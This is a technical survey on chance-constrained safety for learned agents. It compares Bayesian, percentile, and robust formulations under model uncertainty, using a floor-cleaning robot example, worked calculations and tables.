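# Uncertainty about the world model in probabilistic safety constraints for learned agents

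## Chance constraints and the two kinds of uncertainty

A chance constraint permits a decision only if the probability of an unwanted outcome is at or below a set level. Planners apply such constraints to chemical plants, investment portfolios and drone flight paths. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward while respecting safety limits, apply them to learned agents. The probability has to come from a model of the world. A learned agent has too little data to determine which model is right, and the same action can satisfy the constraint under one model and violate it under another.

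### Markov decision processes and a running example

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward for each step, a starting distribution and the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), where P(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In general, it may depend on the whole history so far and may be random. Once the policy and the transition probabilities are fixed, so is the probability of every possible course of events. From here on, "model" means a full specification of the transition probabilities.

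Take a robot that cleans one floor after another. At each floor it has three actions:

- Action A applies a familiar solvent, which damages one floor in a hundred, at random. It earns a reward of 1.
- Action B applies a new, faster solvent and earns 2. The robot has never used it, and two models fit everything it knows. In one, the solvent damages every floor. In the other, it damages none. The robot gives the harmful model a probability of 1 percent and the harmless one 99 percent.
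- The null action leaves the floor alone. It earns nothing and, in this example, damages nothing.

Two states are enough: "last floor sound" and "last floor damaged". In each model, an action has the same transition probabilities from either state. The two models have the same probabilities for A and for the null action. For B, the probability of moving to "last floor damaged" is 1 in one model and 0 in the other.

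### The constraint and its origin

Write π for the policy, M for the model and ε for the tolerated probability of harm, called the risk level. The chance constraint is

P(harm | π, M) ≤ ε.

A policy that meets the constraint is feasible, and the agent looks for the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. The definition of the harm event must include a time span. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022) bounds the probability of failure at any step within a fixed number of steps. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, limit the probability that a run's total cost, with later costs counting for less, exceeds a budget. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that "chance-constrained Markov decision process" is also the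 name of a different problem, in which the constraint applies to uncertain cost or reward parameters.

Chance-constrained programming grew out of work on heating oil. In the 1950s, the operations researchers Charnes, Cooper and Symonds worked for Standard Oil of New Jersey on how much oil to make, store and ship when demand depends on the weather. They published *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* in 1958, and Charnes and Cooper published the general method under its current name a year later. According to Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, the researchers first treated the problem as a game against nature, in which the plan had to hold up against the worst weather an opponent could choose. They gave this up because such "clairvoyant malevolence" seemed a poor description of weather. Company policy was also to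 supply all demand, but some weather would create more demand than the company could possibly meet, as had already happened several times. No plan could satisfy that policy in all weather, so they looked for a rule that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

In that early work, Charnes and colleagues assumed that the planner knows the joint distribution of the random quantities, which a learned agent does not. They also distinguished individual chance constraints, which apply to each requirement separately, from joint ones, which apply to all the requirements together. This distinction also matters for learned agents, because if a hundred independent requirements each hold with probability 99 percent, the probability that all of them hold is only about 37 percent.

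### Limits on expected cost

Much of safe reinforcement learning instead uses constrained Markov decision processes, which cap a policy's expected total cost. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this the most popular approach to safety in the field. Expected costs add up step by step, so if the transition probabilities are known, the problem becomes a linear program that standard software can solve. The probability that the total cost exceeds a budget depends on the entire course of events, so it doesn't add up this way. Lu and Yi recover a step-by-step calculation by tracking the remaining budget alongside the state.

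A cap on expected cost is convenient, but an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 on every run, while another has a cost of 0 on 99 percent of runs and 100 on the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, so the cap treats them alike. A chance constraint on costs above 10 separates them, because the first policy never exceeds 10 and the second does so on 1 percent of runs.

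The two limits are equivalent when a harm either happens once or not at all. *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2022) assigns a cost of 1 when the system enters its failure state and 0 at every other step. If the system can enter that state only once, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. The choice between the two limits therefore matters when harm can recur or comes in different sizes, as it does for the robot.

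### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains even when the model is known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which model is right, and data can in principle reduce it. *It's all in your head* (2026) explains that the names come from the Latin *alea*, a dice game, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up.

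Most real systems contain both kinds of uncertainty. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a drone that flies in gusty wind and whose mass is known only to lie between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. The designer can get probabilities for the wind from weather records but has no source of probabilities for the mass, which has a single true value that the designer doesn't know.

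Researchers disagree about where the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty lies. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, place aleatoric uncertainty in the structure under study and epistemic uncertainty in the observer. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, base the label on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce the uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". *It's all in your head* treats every probability as a degree of belief, whatever its cause.

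Measures of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts) describes a learner with two remaining models, one giving an outcome probability 0 and the other probability 1. The robot's ignorance about B has the same form. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain.

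A safety constraint doesn't require settling most of these questions. Better chemistry might one day explain which floors the familiar solvent damages, and A's risk would then count as epistemic too. The calculation depends on whether each use carries an independent chance of damage or one unknown fact determines the risk of every use. Kiureghian and Ditlevsen stress that in engineering, epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, and a modeller who misjudges the character of that uncertainty may overlook the dependence.

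### The same risk once, a different risk a hundred times

A and B each have a 1 percent predicted risk of damaging a single floor. For B, this is the average over the two models, 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0. Over 100 floors, A damages at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. For B, that probability stays at 1 percent, because the solvent either damages every floor or damages none.

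| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm in one use | 1% | 1% |
| Probability of at least one harm in 100 uses | about 63% | 1% |
| Expected number of harms in 100 uses | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of more than 50 harms in 100 uses | practically 0 | 1% |
| Probability of harm in the second use, if the first was safe | 1% | 0 |

With a risk limit of 5 percent for the whole run of 100 floors, only B passes. Both policies pass if the limit is one expected harm for the run, or a 1 percent risk on each use, judged in advance. An analyst who mistook B's uncertainty for independent randomness at each floor would calculate its risk over the run as 63 percent and reject it. An analyst who mistook A's risk for a single unknown fact would calculate 1 percent and approve a policy that will probably cause harm.

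Hüllermeier and Waegeman report a common Bayesian argument that the source of uncertainty may not matter to an agent forced to make a decision. That seems right if the robot faces only one floor and must act, because the risk is 1 percent either way. But as they point out, an agent can often refuse, delay or act to find out more, and the robot has a null action and many floors ahead of it.

### A thousand copies

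Although repetition over time favours B, deploying many copies of the agent can favour A. If a thousand copies of the robot each treat one floor in a different building, A will lead to about 10 damaged floors, with a more than 99 percent chance that the number is between 2 and 20. With B, there is a 99 percent chance that no floors are damaged and a 1 percent chance that all thousand are. The expected damage is 10 floors in both cases.

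Which solvent is safer now depends on how the harm event is defined. If it is "at least one damaged floor", B is still much safer, because A is almost certain to damage some floor. If it is "more than 50 damaged floors", A's probability is negligible and B's is 1 percent. Some harms are of this second kind, because society can absorb scattered failures but not simultaneous ones. A test applied to each robot separately would not distinguish the solvents, since every robot has a 1 percent risk with either one.

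AI agents have a version of this problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents running on the same large language model can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which makes extra agents less useful as backups. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the capital needed per agent to cover losses at the 99 percent level. The 2026 estimate is $2,245 for a single agent, $153 each for 256 independent agents, and $782 each for 256 agents that share one base model. These figures come from a financial model, not from observed losses. In that model, failures in the shared-model fleet are strongly linked but do not all happen together, so the fleet falls somewhere between the robot's two solvents.

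### What one safe use reveals

Experience also affects the two risks differently. If the robot tries the new solvent on one floor and the floor is undamaged, it can rule out the harmful model by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, because that model gave the result a probability of zero. B is then safe from that point on. A safe use of A leaves its risk at 1 percent. Even if the robot had considered damage rates of 1 percent and 2 percent equally likely, an undamaged floor would raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50 to about 50.3 percent. If it started with no idea of the rate, it would need about 300 undamaged floors in a row to reject a rate of 1 percent or more at the usual 5 percent significance level.

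The robot could exploit this by trying B on one floor, continuing with B if the floor is sound, and otherwise falling back on the null action. The probability of harm is still 1 percent, but the damage is limited to one floor. If robots in a thousand buildings take turns and share the result, the expected damage falls from 10 floors to a hundredth of a floor. They get no such benefit if they all start at the same moment.

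The example is unusually favorable because its harmful model is so extreme. If the solvent damaged only half of all floors under that model, seeing one undamaged floor would cut the model's probability from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent, and some risk would remain. An agent also cannot always learn in time. Queeney and Benosman treat uncertainty about the environment an agent will face after training as irreducible, and reserve "epistemic" for estimation error that more training data can reduce.

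### Which model the probability should come from

The figures for B all come from averaging the two models with weights of 1 and 99 percent. The robot could instead use its nominal model, its single best estimate. In that model the new solvent is harmless, so the probability of harm is 0 and B passes at any risk level. In the harmful model the probability is 100 percent, and B fails at any risk level below that. All three calculations use the same data and evaluate the same action.

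Ordinary engineering has milder cases. Li and colleagues analyze a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, both normally distributed. Its probability of failure is 0.27 percent. But the engineer has only estimated those numbers. If the true mean strength is 45, the same formula gives about 1 percent, so the structure would meet a limit of half a percent with a mean strength of 50 but not with 45.

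Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, makes the same distinction. When the environment is known, the agent's attitude to risk determines what it must know about the hidden state. When the environment is unknown, the agent must also choose among several ways to represent its uncertainty about the environment.

There are four main ways to decide which model or models the probability in the constraint should come from. A Bayesian constraint averages the probability of harm over the models, weighting each by its probability given the data. A robust constraint requires the limit to hold in every model in a chosen set. A distributionally robust constraint requires it to hold under every probability distribution in a chosen set. The fourth approach is to reject an action if its probability of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis.

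## Averaging over possible models: Bayesian safety constraints

In the cleaning example, the robot assigned a probability of 1 percent to the model in which the new solvent is harmful and 99 percent to the one in which it is harmless. Bayesian constraints use probabilities like these. The agent starts with a prior, which is the probability of each model before any data. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, which is the probability of each model given the data.

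### The case for treating ignorance as probability

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible models just as it does to possible outcomes. The robot doesn't know what the new solvent does or which floor the old one will damage next, and it can include both uncertainties in a single calculation. A model with a posterior probability of one in a million adds at most one in a million to the average risk, whatever it predicts, so the agent doesn't have to stop work over every conceivable disaster. It also needs no separate rule for relaxing its caution, because Bayes' rule updates the models' probabilities as data come in.

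Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) describe further practical advantages of the Bayesian approach in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. Designers usually know something about a problem in advance and can encode it in the prior, and an agent can use the posterior to calculate how much an experiment is worth. They also argued that the non-Bayesian methods for handling model error at the time were either very conservative or computationally infeasible. Simeone shows in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent that optimizes only its average results needs nothing from its observations except the posterior. His proof concerns a hidden state in a known environment, but an unknown model can be treated as part of that state.

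### Predictive and percentile constraints

Let p(M) stand for P(harm | π, M), the probability of harm under model M. An agent that is unsure of M is also unsure of p(M), and it can limit p(M) in two ways that are easy to confuse:

- The predictive constraint requires the posterior average of p(M) to be at most ε.
- The percentile constraint requires p(M) to be at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

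Here δ is the tolerated probability that the true model breaks the limit ε.

At the same ε, neither constraint implies the other. For example, with ε = 0.1 percent and δ = 5 percent, the new solvent fails the predictive constraint because its average risk is 1 percent. It passes the percentile constraint because a model with no risk has 99 percent of the weight. An action whose risk is 0.15 percent in models with 60 percent of the weight, and zero in the rest, has an average risk of 0.09 percent and passes the predictive constraint. But it fails the percentile constraint, because δ allows the risk to exceed ε in models with at most 5 percent of the weight, not 60 percent.

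If a policy meets the percentile constraint, its predictive risk is also bounded, though more loosely. The models that break the limit have a total weight of at most δ, and the probability of harm in each is at most 1, so they add at most δ to the average. The remaining models add at most ε, so the predictive risk is at most ε + δ. With the values above, this bound is 5.1 percent, which is weak if the target is 0.1 percent.

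Markov's inequality gives a partial converse. A nonnegative quantity with average m exceeds a level a with probability at most m/a. If the predictive risk is at most ε × δ, then p(M) exceeds ε with probability at most δ, so the percentile constraint holds. With the same values, this guarantee requires a predictive risk of at most 1 in 20,000.

For a single decision, the predictive constraint seems the natural choice because it limits the agent's overall probability of harm. The percentile constraint suits a large fleet better. If thousands of robots take the same action and the true model is M, the share that cause harm will be close to p(M), and the percentile constraint limits the probability that this share exceeds ε.

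However, this constraint places no limit on p(M) in the models it excludes. With δ at 5 percent, it allows the new solvent to be used in a thousand buildings, despite the 1 percent chance of damage in all of them. A stricter alternative limits the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of p(M) over the worst δ share of the posterior. For the new solvent, damage is certain in 1 percentage point of the worst 5 percent and absent in the other 4, so the average is 20 percent and the solvent fails. A policy that meets this limit also meets both of the other constraints.

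### How many safe trials are enough

Suppose an action has a fixed but unknown rate of harm p, and each use is an independent trial at that rate. The agent has used it n times without harm. Its prior was uniform, so every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely. By Bayes' rule the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and its average is

predictive risk of the next use = 1/(n + 2).

A predictive limit of ε = 0.001 therefore requires 998 safe trials. After those trials, the posterior probability that the true rate is above 0.001 is still 37 percent.

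The percentile constraint limits the posterior probability that the rate exceeds ε, which is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹ after n safe trials. Reducing this probability to δ = 0.05 takes about 2,994 safe trials, three times as many as limiting the posterior mean to ε. Limiting the average over the worst 5 percent of the posterior to ε takes almost 4,000. An agent that used Markov's inequality instead of the exact posterior would need 19,998.

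These figures all give the risk of a single use. After n safe uses, the predictive probability of at least one harm in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After 998 safe uses, the chance of some harm in the next 998 is therefore almost exactly 50 percent. Treating each of those uses as an independent risk of 0.001 would give 63 percent, which is the same error as with the new solvent. The agent has to average over models for the whole run rather than separately at each step.

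### Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion

In reinforcement learning, the percentile idea came in as a way of choosing policies by reward. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, start from the fact that estimated models often mispredict how well a strategy will do. Their criterion looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return, where the return is the total reward:

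maximize y, subject to: posterior probability that (expected return under M ≥ y) is at least 1 − δ.

*Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, an earlier conference version, presents percentile optimization as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of an uncertain model. At δ = 0.5 it maximizes the median return, and at δ = 0 the worst-case return. It becomes a safety constraint if the only reward is −1 for a harm that can happen at most once. The expected return is then −p(M), where p(M) is the probability of harm under model M, and a guarantee of y = −ε is the percentile constraint.

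To use the criterion, an agent needs a posterior over transition probabilities. The usual choice for each state and action is a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one parameter for each possible next state. When the agent sees a transition, it adds 1 to the parameter of the state it reached. The average probability of a state is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026) start every parameter at 1 in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*. With two outcomes this is the uniform prior, and the average probability of an outcome not seen in n transitions is again 1/(n + 2).

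Delage and Mannor proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard for posteriors in general, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from choosing which models to give up. For example, if the posterior consists of 100 equally likely models and δ is 5 percent, the policy may fall short in any five of them, and there are more than 75 million ways to choose those five.

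The planner can't avoid this problem by working through the states one at a time. In an ordinary Markov decision process, it can use dynamic programming, computing the value of later states and then picking the best action in each earlier one. That works because expected rewards add up, but percentiles don't, so the right action in one state depends on which models the policy already does badly under because of its actions in other states.

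Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this obstacle applies to nearly all criteria that depend only on how a policy's expected return is distributed across models and that never fall when the return rises. If the true model is fixed but unknown, only the worst case and the best case allow dynamic programming. Even the plain average doesn't, and maximizing it is NP-hard. An agent can easily check the predictive risk of a given policy, but searching for the policy with the lowest average risk runs into the same difficulty. The average becomes tractable if a fresh model is drawn at every step, but that assumption replaces uncertainty about a fixed model with ordinary randomness.

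For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor approximate the criterion with a formula based on the means and covariances of the transition probabilities. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report in their survey that the resulting policy is within an error of order 1/√(δN) of the best one, where N is the number of observations of the least-observed action in any state. Quadrupling N halves this bound. If the agent has never tried an action, as with the robot and the new solvent, N is zero and there is no bound. The survey also describes Chen and Bowling's "k-of-N" criterion, which draws N models from the posterior and averages over the k in which the policy does worst. This approximates conditional value-at-risk and can be solved efficiently.

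Setting δ to zero doesn't help either. A Dirichlet posterior leaves some weight near every possible list of probabilities, however much data the agent has, so the worst case never improves. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call the criterion "useless" when δ is zero. Similarly, (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹ in the trial calculation shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

### Caution at every step: Bayesian risk MDPs

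A Bayesian risk Markov decision process restores step-by-step planning by applying caution at each step instead of once to the whole run. In Lin and Zhou (2023), *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, the agent computes an action's expected cost, including later costs, under each model in the posterior. A risk measure, such as a high percentile or the conditional value-at-risk, reduces these expected costs to a single number, and the agent takes the action with the lowest number. The posterior is part of the state, so the plan allows for what the agent will have learned by the next step. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the true model and the optimal value converges to the true optimal value. The drawback is that there are infinitely many possible posteriors, so Lin and Zhou plan with a finite selection of them and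 compute upper and lower bounds on the exact answer.

Nesting the caution this way avoids the impossibility result, because the criterion no longer depends only on the distribution of total returns. Benyamine and colleagues note that nested criteria are harder to interpret. For example, a 5 percent level at each step does not guarantee a 5 percent level over the whole run.

Song and colleagues show how to convert an overall guarantee into a per-step level for one version, in which the agent evaluates each step at a chosen percentile of the posterior. They keep the current posterior throughout planning and treat the model as drawn afresh at each step. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its values similarly, with a broader class of risk measures. Song and colleagues prove that a per-step level of 1 − 0.95^(1/S), where S is the number of states, is enough for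 a guarantee that holds with 95 percent posterior probability from every state. That level is about 0.5 percent for 10 states and 0.05 percent for 100. The result is a valid lower bound on the percentile value, but as the number of states grows, the agent has to plan for more extreme models at each step.

The chosen percentile also controls how much the agent explores. Actions with uncertain results look worse than they probably are at percentiles below the median and better at those above it, so the agent avoids them in the first case and seeks them out in the second. Song and colleagues prove that for a fixed policy this distortion shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is now the total number of observations. Their algorithm starts at a low percentile and raises it over time, most for actions it has rarely tried. Averaged over the prior, its total shortfall against the best policy grows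 roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

The tests ran each method 100 times in two small environments. RiverSwim is a chain of states with a tiny reward at the near end and the main reward at the far end. In the six-state version, an agent fixed at the 10th percentile stayed near the start and earned little more than the tiny reward. In the ten-state version, agents fixed at the 10th, 30th and 50th percentiles all got stuck. The adaptive agent reached the far end and had a smaller shortfall than posterior sampling, a standard method that draws one model from the posterior and acts as if it were true.

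The other environment was a version of FrozenLake, a grid with holes, in which a shortcut led into a hole 70 or 90 percent of the time. Caution helped here, and all the percentile methods had a smaller shortfall than posterior sampling. The 30th percentile generally did better than the 50th, but the 10th could do worse than the 30th.

These experiments measure reward, and none of them limits the probability of harm. The adaptive schedule would be dangerous in a safety constraint because it ends up optimistic about the actions the agent has tried least. Such optimism is a sensible way to find a distant reward, but not to learn whether an action does irreversible damage.

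Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, apply the risk measure once, to the loss of the whole policy. This allows losses that don't add up step by step, but it rules out dynamic programming, so they improve the policy by gradient steps. They prove that the error falls with the square root of both the number of steps and the number of samples. In general, the method reaches only a policy that small changes can't improve, which may not be the best one. They also prove that a version that keeps collecting data converges to the best policy in the true environment.

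### Building a set of models from the posterior

A planner can also make the percentile constraint solvable by replacing it with a stricter condition. It picks a set of models that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability and requires the policy to meet the limit in every one of them. Any policy that passes satisfies the percentile constraint, because the models outside the set have a total probability of at most δ. But a policy that breaks the limit only in a few very unlikely models fails this test if one of them is in the set, even though it satisfies the percentile constraint.

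In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russel (2019) build such a set by sampling. For each state and action, they draw transition probabilities from the posterior, take the average as the center, and find the smallest radius that leaves out no more than δ/(SA) of the samples, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Dividing δ by SA keeps the total probability of a miss at most δ.

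The classical alternative, a confidence region, needs no prior. At the 95 percent level, it contains the true model for at least 95 percent of the datasets that model could produce. A common construction uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a radius of √((2/n) ln(SA2^S/δ)) in the sum of the absolute differences between transition probabilities. For the harmless trials above, with two states and one action, this region would exclude rates above 0.001 only after about 2.5 million safe trials, compared with 2,994 for the exact posterior.

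Most of that gap comes from the inequality rather than the lack of a prior. Hoeffding's bound does not use the fact that the observed harm rate is zero. An exact classical test needs 2,995 safe trials, one more than the Bayesian calculation. Petrik and Russell expect that a sharper inequality would shrink the classical sets.

They also give two reasons why a set can be smaller than any confidence region, including a Bayesian one. A confidence region makes the guarantee hold for every way of valuing the next states at once, even one chosen with knowledge of the true model. It also makes the guarantee hold for every policy, although the agent will use only one. Their algorithm therefore starts with a small set, finds the best policy for it, checks whether the guarantee holds for that policy, and enlarges the set if it doesn't.

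In a test with one action and five outcomes, the guarantee was allowed to fail in 5 percent of datasets. The Hoeffding sets and the ordinary posterior sets never failed, so they were larger than necessary, while the tailored sets failed at about the permitted rate. In full decision problems, even the tailored sets never failed, so they were also overcautious.

The guarantee depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (Behzadian, Russel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two good outcomes worth 0.25 each and a bad one worth −1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the average return is about 0.19. A standard set holding 80 percent of the posterior guarantees a return of only −0.06. Another set with the same share of the posterior and about the same volume guarantees 0.16. It is narrower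 in the probability of the bad outcome and wider in the split between the two good ones, which doesn't affect the return. An agent that required a return of at least zero would reject the policy with the standard set and accept it with the other.

### When the prior decides

Critics of Bayesian constraints object that when harms are rare, the estimated risk depends mostly on the prior. In the trial calculation, suppose the agent instead assigns probability one half to the action never causing harm, and spreads the other half uniformly over all rates. This prior is plausible, since many actions are harmless. After n safe trials, the probability that the action can cause harm is 1/(n + 2), and if it can, the average rate is also 1/(n + 2). The predictive risk is therefore 1/(n + 2)², which falls below 0.001 after 30 trials, while a uniform prior alone takes 998 trials to reach 0.001.

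| Prior | Safe trials for predictive risk ≤ 0.001 | Safe trials for the percentile constraint (ε = 0.001, δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all rates | 998 | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance | 499 | about 1,920 |
| One half on "harm is impossible", the rest uniform | 30 | 18 |
| Uniform Dirichlet over 1,000 next states, one of them harmful | 0 | 1,996 |

The prior in the last row contains an assumption that designers may not realize they have made. With every Dirichlet parameter at 1, the predictive risk of the single harmful state is 1/(n + 1,000), so the action passes the predictive constraint before anyone has tried it. The agent's confidence comes entirely from how finely the designer divided the harmless outcomes.

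The choice of prior makes little difference when harms are common. After 100 harms in 10,000 trials, the first three priors in the table all give a predictive risk between 1.00 and 1.01 percent. When harms are rare, the data take longer to outweigh the prior. The probability of 30 safe trials in a row is 97 percent if the true rate of harm is 0.1 percent, and still 74 percent if the rate is 1 percent. An agent that approves the action after 30 safe trials is therefore relying mainly on its prior.

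The same dependence affects guarantees for agents that learn as they go. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, study an agent with a limit on expected cost. Before each episode, the agent draws a model from the posterior and plans with a slightly stricter limit, which it relaxes as it learns. They prove that the total violation, averaged over the prior, stays below a constant however many episodes there are. The violation can still be large in a world that is unlikely under the prior. Episodes below the limit also offset episodes above it. The proof also assumes that every model possible under the prior has some policy that meets the limit with a known margin.

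A Bayesian can fairly reply that a prior may contain real evidence. If half of all similar solvents have turned out to be inert, an agent that ignored this would discard useful data. The reply depends on having such a record, so it is weak when the agent faces something without precedent. Data cannot raise the probability of a model that started at zero, and when harms are rare, other models may keep roughly their original weights for hundreds of trials.

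## Requiring safety in every model of a set: robust constraints

A designer who cannot defend a prior can do without one. A robust constraint uses a set of models that might be true, called the uncertainty set, and attaches no probabilities to them. Writing U for the set, a policy π is feasible if

max over M in U of P(harm | π, M) ≤ ε.

The risk must stay within the limit even in the worst model in the set. For the drone of uncertain mass, the controller must be safe at every mass from 0.75 to 1.25 kg.

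### A guarantee without a prior

If the set contains the true model, the true risk is at most ε, whichever model that is. Two people with opposite priors can therefore accept the same guarantee if they agree on the set.

A set built from data will sometimes exclude the true model. An exercise in Grand-Clément's lecture notes shows that the worst-case guarantee holds at least as often as the set contains the true model. If the set contains the true model 95 percent of the time, the confidence shortfall δ is therefore at most 5 percent. It may be smaller, because the policy can be safe even when the true model is outside the set.

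The robust constraint also suits the thousand cleaning robots. Each robot's risk is at most ε in every model in the set, so the expected share of damaged floors is too. If the set includes the harmful model, the constraint rejects the new solvent, which could ruin all thousand floors at once.

The main weakness of a robust constraint is its sensitivity to where the set's boundary is drawn. The new solvent's worst-case risk is 100 percent if the set includes the harmful model and 0 if it doesn't. A Bayesian average gives a very unlikely model very little weight, but a robust constraint counts it in full if it is inside the set and ignores it if it is just outside. The designer has to justify the boundary instead of the weights, and if the set is too large, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint.

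### Planning against an adversary

To check the constraint, a planner must find the worst model in a set that may contain infinitely many. Researchers study this problem as the robust Markov decision process, in which an imaginary adversary sees the agent's policy and then picks the worst transition probabilities in the set. The idea goes back at least to Satia and Lave in 1973. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) credits the first efficient methods to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

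For sets in general, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors that uses a well-known hard problem, deciding whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Each town becomes a state, and the adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along the roads. The probabilities of the moves out of each town must add up to 1, and so must those of the moves into it. The agent earns a reward whenever it is in its home town, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. Because of the rule about moves into each town, the average time between visits home can't exceed the number of towns. The adversary can make every return take exactly that long only if a full round trip exists, so an algorithm that could always compute the worst case would also solve the round-trip problem.

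The rule about moves into each town makes the problem hard because it ties the probabilities at one state to those at others. Rectangularity is the assumption that there are no such ties. In an s-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the transition probabilities at each state independently of its choices at other states. In an (s, a)-rectangular set, it can also choose them separately for each action.

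The adversary then faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which its aim is to cause harm, and dynamic programming can solve it. Let W(s) be the worst-case probability of harm from state s onward. It is 1 once the harm has happened and 0 if time runs out first. For an (s, a)-rectangular set, the planner works backward from the last step with

W(s) = Σₐ π(s, a) × max over P(s, a) of Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) W(s′).

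Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the W on the right is for the next step, and the maximum is over all transition probabilities that the set allows for that state and action. For an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for all actions in a state together, so the maximum goes outside the sum over actions.

*Efficient Algorithms* studies s-rectangular sets in which all the actions in a state share one budget for departures from the nominal model. The adversary can't fully distort every action, so these sets are less pessimistic than sets that give each action the whole budget. The agent may need to randomize among actions to do best under an s-rectangular set, whereas an (s, a)-rectangular set always has an optimal deterministic policy.

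Grand-Clément proves that the recursion gives the right optimum for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discounting only if the set of models is s-rectangular, or becomes s-rectangular once all mixtures of its models are added.

### Two steps with one unknown

Suppose the cleaning robot applies a solvent of unknown strength and then rinses the floor. A weak solvent leaves a residue more often than a strong one, but its residue is less corrosive. Let q be the probability of a residue. The rinse can damage the floor only if there is a residue, and then does so with probability 20% − q. The robot knows only that q is between 2% and 18%, so the probability of damage after a residue is also between 2% and 18%.

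An interval model keeps the two ranges but ignores the link between them. The recursion starts with the rinse, where the worst-case risk is 18 percent with a residue and 0 without one. At the earlier step, the adversary sets the probability of a residue to its maximum, also 18 percent. The worst-case risk for the whole job is therefore 0.18 × 0.18 + 0.82 × 0, or 3.24 percent.

No solvent of fixed strength carries that risk. The true risk is q × (20% − q), which is never more than 1 percent.

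| | Probability of a residue | Probability of damage after a residue | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest solvent | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| Medium solvent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Weakest solvent | 18% | 2% | 0.36% |
| Worst case in the interval model | 18% | 18% | 3.24% |

With a risk limit of 2 percent, the job is safe at every possible strength, yet it fails the test in the interval model.

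Rectangularity overstates the risk here because changing the unknown strength raises one of the two probabilities and lowers the other. When the same value is worst at every step, the recursion gives the exact worst-case risk. For example, if a robot repeats an action whose unknown harm rate is between 0 and 2 percent, the worst-case risk over 100 floors is about 87 percent with or without rectangularity.

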